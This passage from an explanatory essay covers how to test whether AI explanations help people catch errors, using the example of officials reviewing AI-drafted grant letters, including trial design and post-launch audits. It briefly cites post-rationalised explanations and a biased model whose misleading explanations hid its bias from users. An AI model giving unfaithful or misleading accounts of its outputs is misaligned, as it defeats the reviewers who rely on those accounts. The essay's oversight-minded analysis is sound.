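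The students were also reviewing suggestions for their own text, which they knew well, and half of the suggestions were flawed. An officer will see far fewer errors and may end up writing "fine" beside every paragraph. Asking for one reason that requires looking something up would probably work better. For a refusal, the software could leave an empty field where the officer types the date of application and the name of the document it appears in. An officer who opens the form to fill in the field will find that the date is 3 March.

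### Limits of the reader

In some of these experiments, people missed the mistake even though they had all the information they needed to find it. A more careful reader could have done better with the same explanation, so these failures are at least partly the reader's fault.

One limit on links is the time it takes to check them. Kim's participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. At an extra minute per link, an officer would need 20 minutes to check a letter with 20 linked statements, which may be longer than it takes to write the letter. Officers will have to choose which statements to check, and they may skip a wrong date that looks ordinary. In the Traceable Text study, by contrast, people were led to the faulty passages by set questions, and links helped them a great deal.

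People with little time can accept a fluent explanation instead of checking the answer. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question to Theta. When Theta gave a wrong answer without reasons or sources, 65% wanted to ask something, but only 28% wanted to when it gave reasons. Giving reasons reduced questions just as much when Theta was right. Some of Si's participants said they trusted ChatGPT because its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia passages, but some of these quotations or the reasoning based on them were wrong.

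Asking the model more questions doesn't reliably help either. In Kim's preliminary study, 16 participants first answered with ChatGPT's help and then tried again with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answer in 3 of 47 cases but became more confident in 19, some because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

People can also mistake a justification for a causal explanation. Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's answers described, at least to some extent, how it had reached them. One participant thought a citation implied that the information had come from the cited source, which is not true of post-rationalised citations. Palod's participants were more likely to say they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read reasons another model had written afterwards (83%) than when they read the actual reasoning trace (56.5%), although only the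 trace could have influenced the answer.

Subject knowledge helps people find flaws that attention alone would not reveal. In the writing experiment, some students recognised the invented theory because it contradicted what they knew about learning. Tao and colleagues worry that making people write reasons will mainly help those who already know the subject. They couldn't test this, because the experiment was anonymous and didn't measure what students knew beforehand. In the exam experiment, when people said they knew the answer to a problem, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time without any explanation, compared with about 47% for other problems.

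What people think they know can also mislead them. When Si's participants rejected a correct explanation, they most often relied on a guess or on something they thought they knew. Remembering a tour of Alcatraz, one participant wrongly believed that well-behaved prisoners could use a music room.

The results for trivia questions may exaggerate how easily an AI's reasons would mislead officers, who usually know far more about their subject than the people in these experiments knew about theirs. But the physicians who missed errors in drafted messages also knew their subject. A reviewer who knows the grant rules still has to think of applying them to the sentence that contains the error.

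### Limits of the explanation

Even an expert with plenty of time can't find evidence that an explanation leaves out. In Si's experiment, the ten Wikipedia passages contained everything needed to judge a claim only 81.5% of the time. When something was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people who relied on the passages or explanations also did worse. An officer would have the same problem if given a link to the deadline but not to its exceptions.

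The explanation may also be wrong. Sources helped Kim's participants partly because the researchers had checked them. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented links might make an answer look more trustworthy without giving people a way to test it. Similarly, an orange highlight on a correct date would make the officer check the file unnecessarily, and a purple highlight on a wrong one could stop them from checking.

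More detail doesn't always make an explanation more useful. When Theta was wrong, 32% of participants found the right answer with sources alone, but only 23% did when they were also given reasons. The reasons probably made the wrong answer more convincing and gave people less cause to open the links. People opened links slightly less often when given reasons, though this difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the reasons but didn't test that layout.

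A detailed explanation can also make it harder to see which part matters. Lim's participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement ranged from 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts to 0.37 for Self-Consistency. The readers' own limits may partly explain the low agreement, but the solutions had only about four steps. If people can't agree on the important step in a short puzzle, a long trace for the grant letter is unlikely to help them notice the date.

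Improving the explanation and giving reviewers more time therefore solve different problems. With a link to the application form, the officer can find the right date in a few seconds, whereas an extra hour spent on a paragraph about strict deadlines won't reveal the mistake.

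## How to test whether an explanation helps

Tests of explanations measure at least four different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a supplier offers the city a feature that explains every drafted letter, and reports that officers in other cities like it. The city still wouldn't know whether the feature would help its own officers find more mistakes.

| What the test measures | A typical test | What can still be wrong |
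|---|---|---|
| Whether people like the explanation | Officers rate it, or choose between two explanations | It may be convincing and false |
| Whether it is faithful | Researchers change the file and see whether the letter changes as the explanation implies | Officers may not be able to understand or use it |
| Whether it lets people predict the model | Officers see a new file and say what the letter will contain | Officers may correctly predict a letter that is wrong |
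| Whether people judge drafts better with it | Officers review drafts with known errors | It may be unfaithful, and so mislead whoever tries to fix the software |

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a printout of all the model's parameters, which would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it. The sentence about strict deadlines and equal treatment has the opposite fault, because it is false but officers might still like it.

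### Levels of evaluation

Tests also differ in how closely they resemble real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses the real task and the people who normally do it, such as doctors diagnosing patients. For the city, officers would review grant letters.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses a simpler task, often with people who have no special training. Volunteers might look for a wrong date in a short letter.
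- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. Researchers calculate something that is supposed to indicate a good explanation, such as how short it is.

The removal tests for sources and the hint tests for reasoning traces belong to the last level. These tests are easy to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the calculated quantity matters. For tests on the real task, they recommend comparing the software's explanations with explanations written by people. The city could ask an experienced officer to annotate some of the drafts. If those notes don't help other officers, better software probably won't either.

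Application-grounded tests are slow and expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language software, reported that researchers rarely ran them. Even in a realistic setting, a test has to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If officers use the new feature for a month and then only fill in a satisfaction survey, the city won't know how many errors they missed.

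### Why ratings are weak evidence

People can prefer the explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each meal and was wrong for a quarter of them. Its recommendations were explained with either four photographs of meals it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had detected.

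The 65 people who received explanations saw both photographs and lists. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. Yet 63% of them preferred the AI that gave lists and 65% trusted it more, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the lists even though people missed more of the AI's errors with them.

Overall accuracy would also have hidden the difference, because the AI was right most of the time, and in those cases people did about equally well with both kinds of explanation. The same will be true of the grant letters if most of them are sound, so the city has to count the results for faulty drafts separately.

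The ratings also depended on the task. Another 183 people saw the same meals and the correct answers, and had to predict what the AI would decide. Of these, 62% preferred the photographs. They predicted the AI's decision correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. So the prediction task did not show that one kind was better for catching the AI's mistakes, and people's preference was the opposite of that in the real task. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

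They attribute the difference to the prediction task, which forces people to study the AI's explanations, while people who just want the right answer can ignore them. A small follow-up was consistent with this. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Most of the 11 were graduate students, so they may simply have had different tastes. But the city should be wary of sitting beside officers and asking them to talk through their reviews, because the officers may then check more carefully than usual.

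Trust is an especially poor measure, because a false explanation can increase it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. Using puzzles, Lim and colleagues also found some evidence, though mixed, that the layouts people like most aren't the best for finding errors.

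Researchers still rely on ratings. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of explaining why software had classified an online product review as fake or genuine. One was a written explanation by ChatGPT, based on what ten people said they look for in fake reviews. The other highlighted the words that had most influenced a different classifier. For each of six reviews, 166 people compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

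People preferred the written explanations by a wide margin, with averages of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for support with decisions. One explanation, for example, included the detail that a reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, which is much easier to follow than a few coloured words.

But the study can't show that the written explanations led to better decisions. "Support with decisions" means that people agreed, for example, that the explanation had helped them decide. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so nobody had a chance to reject a wrong classification. The instructions also asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and would presumably produce a convincing one for a wrong classification too.

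The separate ratings also did not provide separate evidence. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, where 1 means that one rating perfectly predicts the other. People seem to have formed one general impression and used it to answer most of the questions. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say that they measured neither behaviour nor faithfulness. They argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. That is defensible for a single decision, and Fok and Weld take a similar view of that case, but it makes measuring the decisions people make even more important.

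### Predicting what the model will write

A stricter test, called counterfactual simulatability, is whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do with a different input. Chen and colleagues developed a version of it for written explanations of yes-or-no answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the model to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was reasonable and factually correct, but it gave the reader a wrong idea of how the model would answer.

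On such questions, the models' answers matched what people had inferred from the explanations about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more sensible did not help them predict the answers any better. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to produce explanations people approve of may not make its behaviour more predictable.

A letter is harder to predict than a yes or no, because nobody can guess its exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore break the explanation into small elements and check whether each appears in the model's output for new inputs. For example, if the model explains that a refusal letter includes the date of application, the deadline and the reason for refusal, the explanation has three elements. The researchers create new inputs, such as files from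 other applicants, and keep only those to which every element applies.

Precision measures how much of what the explanation led people to expect turns up in the new output. For an explanation *e* and the model's output *M*(*x*′) on a new input *x*′,

precision = (number of elements of *e* that appear in *M*(*x*′)) / (number of elements of *e*).

If the new letter gives the deadline and the reason but no date of application, precision is 2/3. The researchers average the precision over the new inputs, then over the explanations.

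Generality measures how varied the inputs are that the explanation covers:

generality = 1 − average of *α*(*x*′, *x*″),

where *α*(*x*′, *x*″) is the similarity of two of the new inputs, and the average covers all pairs. If three new files have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, generality is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An explanation that applied only to refusals of roof repairs in March could be very precise but would have low generality.

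Limpijankit and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on news summaries and medical suggestions in reply to patients' questions. The model wrote its explanation either before or after the output.

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the summary | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the summary | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the suggestion | 0.20 | 0.51 |
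| Medical suggestions | After the suggestion | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Models may explain skill-based tasks, such as summarising, better than tasks that depend on knowledge. A small change in a patient's question can completely change the right advice. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice may be to stop taking it.

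The comparison is less clear than the scores make it look. The instructions for news summaries asked the model for only general themes, such as including the key event, which most people would expect of a summary without any explanation. The researchers didn't measure how many elements people would have expected anyway. For the medical task, GPT-4 Turbo also had to split the explanations into elements, and annotators found that it split only 57% of them correctly, compared with 96% for news. Some of the low precision may therefore be due to splitting errors.

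Six students in this study checked whether the elements appeared in the inputs and outputs, but nobody predicted anything. The test checks only whether an element is present, so a prediction that a letter will contain "the date of application" would count as correct even if the letter gave the wrong date.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it. With about 700 predictions in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 without the explanation to 4.38 with it.

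Some explanations helped people predict the model's answer to a second question because they stated a rule that the model applied to both questions. Others led people away from a correct prediction. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers.

When language models made the predictions instead of people, explanations raised accuracy much more, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. One model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. So Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations help other models predict a model's answers doesn't establish that the explanations help people.

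An officer who could predict every draft perfectly still wouldn't know from that whether a particular letter was right. For example, an officer who knows that the software always takes the last date in the file might correctly predict that the next letter will contain the inspection date. The officer then knows which files need care, but the letter is still wrong. Once a draft exists, the officer doesn't need to predict it and can compare it with the file instead. Even an officer who can't predict the software at all may do this well.

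### A trial for the grant office

To find out whether an explanation helps officers review letters, the city has to give them letters with known errors. The following trial is constructed, and all its results are invented:

1. Take closed grant files, remove personal details, and have the software draft letters. Experienced officers check the drafts in advance and agree on which are sound and which contain an error.
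2. Recruit 60 reviewers, if necessary from several cities, and assign them at random to three groups of 20.
3. Give each reviewer 20 drafts with their files. Six of the drafts contain one seeded error each. In four of these, a statement is false, and in the other two, something required is missing, such as the right of appeal.
4. Show one group only the drafts and files. Show another group the real explanation as well, and show the remaining group a placebo explanation.
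5. Ask the reviewers to approve each draft or stop it and mark the problem. Record their decisions and how long they take.

A placebo explanation has the same length and layout as the real one but contains no information about the particular draft. It might say that the software compares the documents in the file with the city's policy and follows the standard form for letters. Without a group of officers who receive the placebo, the city couldn't tell whether the real explanation's content helped or whether any extra text would have made officers slow down or become more suspicious.

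Each group reviews 400 drafts, of which 120 contain an error and 280 are sound. Suppose these are the results:

| Group | Errors caught | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 66 of 120 (55%) | 28 of 280 (10%) | 1.41 |
| Placebo explanation | 82 of 120 (68%) | 55 of 280 (20%) | 1.33 |
| Real explanation | 84 of 120 (70%) | 56 of 280 (20%) | 1.37 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that officers with explanations caught 27% more errors, but those officers also stopped twice as many sound letters. Someone could catch every error by stopping every letter without reading any, so you can't tell from the number of errors caught alone whether people have become better reviewers.

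The measure *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines both results:

*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty drafts stopped) − *z*(share of sound drafts stopped).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 10% becomes −1.28. For the officers who saw only the drafts, *d*′ = 0.13 − (−1.28) = 1.41. For those with the real explanation, *d*′ is 0.52 − (−0.84), or 1.37 when calculated from the unrounded values.

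The idea behind the formula is that every draft arouses some suspicion, and the officer stops a draft when the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the bell curves for faulty and sound drafts overlap. The distance between their centres is *d*′, so a *d*′ of 0 means the officer can't tell faulty drafts from sound ones. If the officer lowers the threshold, they catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but *d*′ stays the same.

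That is roughly what happened here. The explanation made officers more suspicious of all letters without helping them tell good drafts from bad. The placebo had almost the same effect, which suggests the real explanation's content contributed little. If officers with the explanation had caught 84 errors with only 28 false alarms, *d*′ would have been 1.81.

More suspicion could still be useful. If 50 of every 1,000 drafts in ordinary work contain an error, then at the rates in the table, officers with explanations would catch about 35 of these errors instead of 27 or 28, and would stop 190 sound letters instead of 95. That is about 13 extra false alarms for each additional error caught. The city may be happy to accept this if a false alarm takes three minutes and an error loses a resident a grant. But it might get the same result without buying anything, by asking officers to be stricter.

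The trial is also too small to be conclusive. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error for the difference in *d*′ between two groups would be about ±0.4, so the trial might miss a rise from 1.41 to 1.81. The real margin would be wider, because each officer's 20 judgements are correlated, as are different officers' judgements of the same draft. If all 60 officers saw the same six errors, the result would depend heavily on those six, so it would be better to draw each officer's errors from a larger pool.

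The totals can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of error. Of the 120 errors in each group, 80 are false statements and 40 are omissions. The officers who saw only the drafts might have caught 50 false statements and 16 omissions, while those with the real explanation caught 70 and 14. Links attached to statements could plausibly cause this, because they direct attention to what the letter contains. The city would then have a reason to keep the links and add a list of required contents, but it could not learn this from the total of 84 alone.

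The software should also record how long officers spend on each letter, since their impressions of time saved are only another rating. Officers who take six minutes per letter with an explanation, instead of four without, may catch more errors just because they spend longer. An explanation that halves the time but leaves *d*′ unchanged would still be well worth having.

Lastly, the city should count how often officers mark the actual error. If an officer stops the letter with the wrong date because its apology is too long, they have prevented a mistake by luck, and may send the letter with the date still wrong once the apology is shorter.

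### Who decides what counts as an error

The trial depends on knowing which drafts are faulty, which is harder than it seems. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes. It also showed how much this figure depends on the counting method.

A language model first searched every note for possible errors. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then compared each important possible error with the transcript of the consultation. The researchers told both models to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. Another model decided when the two disagreed. Of 5,898 possible errors, 618 remained.

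For 115 of the notes, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 check the same 1,295 candidates again, changing only the instruction, which was now lenient. Claude was now to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went on record, even if minor or arguable.

| Who checked the candidates | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
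| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction alone raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. So the same scribes could be reported as making errors in about a quarter of their notes or in nearly all. Fox and colleagues don't treat either figure as the true rate, and they recommend that buyers who are given an error rate ask how the supplier counted the errors.

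The method also affects which kinds of error seem most common. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with more than half in the earlier audits. One reason is that the strict models accepted 24.6% of the candidate inventions but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A model can check whether a statement appears in the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The grant office would face the same problem if it compared two suppliers whose figures came from different checkers.

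Human judgment isn't an obvious standard either. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Fox and colleagues concede that either nearly all the candidates could have been real, or clinicians could tend to agree when shown a supposed error.

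In the grant trial, the seeded errors are known, but whether the 280 "sound" drafts are sound depends on what counts as an error. If minor flaws count, most of these drafts probably contain something to correct. An officer who stops a letter because it says "the relevant requirements" without naming them might be raising a false alarm or doing the job well. If the city counts such cases as false alarms, it will underestimate the officers, and perhaps the explanation that drew their attention to the vague phrase.

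The city should therefore write down what counts as an error before the trial starts. It could count anything that might change the decision, the amount of money or the resident's ability to appeal, and record matters of style separately. If an officer stops a letter that was thought to have no errors, someone who doesn't know which group the officer was in should decide whether the objection is valid. That person should also receive some passages that nobody objected to, so that they don't agree with objections automatically.

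### Artificial errors and alert reviewers

Seeded errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. For example, a researcher who invents a wrong date may choose one that is obviously wrong, or may hide it better than a model would. Whole invented cases can also differ from real ones. In the scribe study, the researchers wrote 30 consultations with details that scribes tend to get wrong. But only 18.3% of the notes on these contained confirmed errors, compared with 43.4% of the notes on recorded consultations between British doctors and actors playing patients.

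Planting errors by hand would also make the links seem more useful in a trial than they are. Suppose someone changes 3 March to 12 April in a correct letter. If the software then looks for a source, it finds no document with that date, and the missing link reveals the error. When the model makes the mistake itself, the letter says 14 April and the link leads to the inspection report, which does contain that date. An explanation generated before the manual change might even mention the original date, 3 March.

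The best material is therefore errors the software made on its own, together with the explanations it produced for them. The city can generate many drafts from old files and keep the faulty ones. This takes longer and may produce too few examples of rare but serious errors. The city has to add those by hand and should report the results for them separately.

Reviewers also behave differently when they know they are being tested. They may read each letter closely because they expect errors, which they will soon find, since 30% of the drafts contain them. If explanations mainly help by reminding people to check, they may have little effect on officers who are already alert. If officers normally skip the explanations, a test in which they study every one will exaggerate the benefit. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but both may still behave differently than they would in their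 normal work.

A more realistic method is to mix seeded drafts into normal work. If one draft in 50 contains a seeded error, an officer has to review 300 drafts to see six seeded ones. The city should tell officers beforehand that this will happen, without saying when, and promise not to use the results to discipline them. The software must block every seeded draft from being sent, whatever the officer decides.

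### Monitoring after launch

Even a good trial covers only one version of the software and a few weeks of work. Suppliers change their models, cities change their forms, and officers get used to the tool. Fox and colleagues report that participants at a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator warned that clinicians may check less as a product proves reliable. They also report that NHS England tells organisations adopting AI scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate and keep auditing their own records.

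For the grant office, the simplest audit is to pick sent letters at random each month and have a second officer check them against the files. This officer shouldn't see the explanation or know who approved the letter. The sample needs to be fairly large. If 4% of the letters sent contain a serious error, a sample of 50 will contain none in about 13% of months, and the city might wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away. In the scribe study, a sample of 115 notes put the share with an error between 20.5% and 36.6%, a range Fox and colleagues consider too wide to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

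The audit should include letters that officers wrote without AI, if there are any. Otherwise the city can't tell whether a 4% error rate is worse than before. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study in which reviewers reported invented content in 31% of AI-written notes, but also in 20% of notes written by physicians.

Complaints can't replace an audit. Residents who wrongly receive a grant have little reason to complain, and those wrongly refused one may assume the city is right. Residents are especially unlikely to challenge a letter that leaves out the right of appeal, because it doesn't tell them how.

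The city may not know when the model has changed. None of the three scribe products gave the researchers a version number. The city can keep a fixed set of old files and have the software draft several letters from each every month. If the number of wrong dates suddenly rises or falls by more than chance would explain, something has probably changed, and the city should repeat the trial with its officers before relying on the old results.
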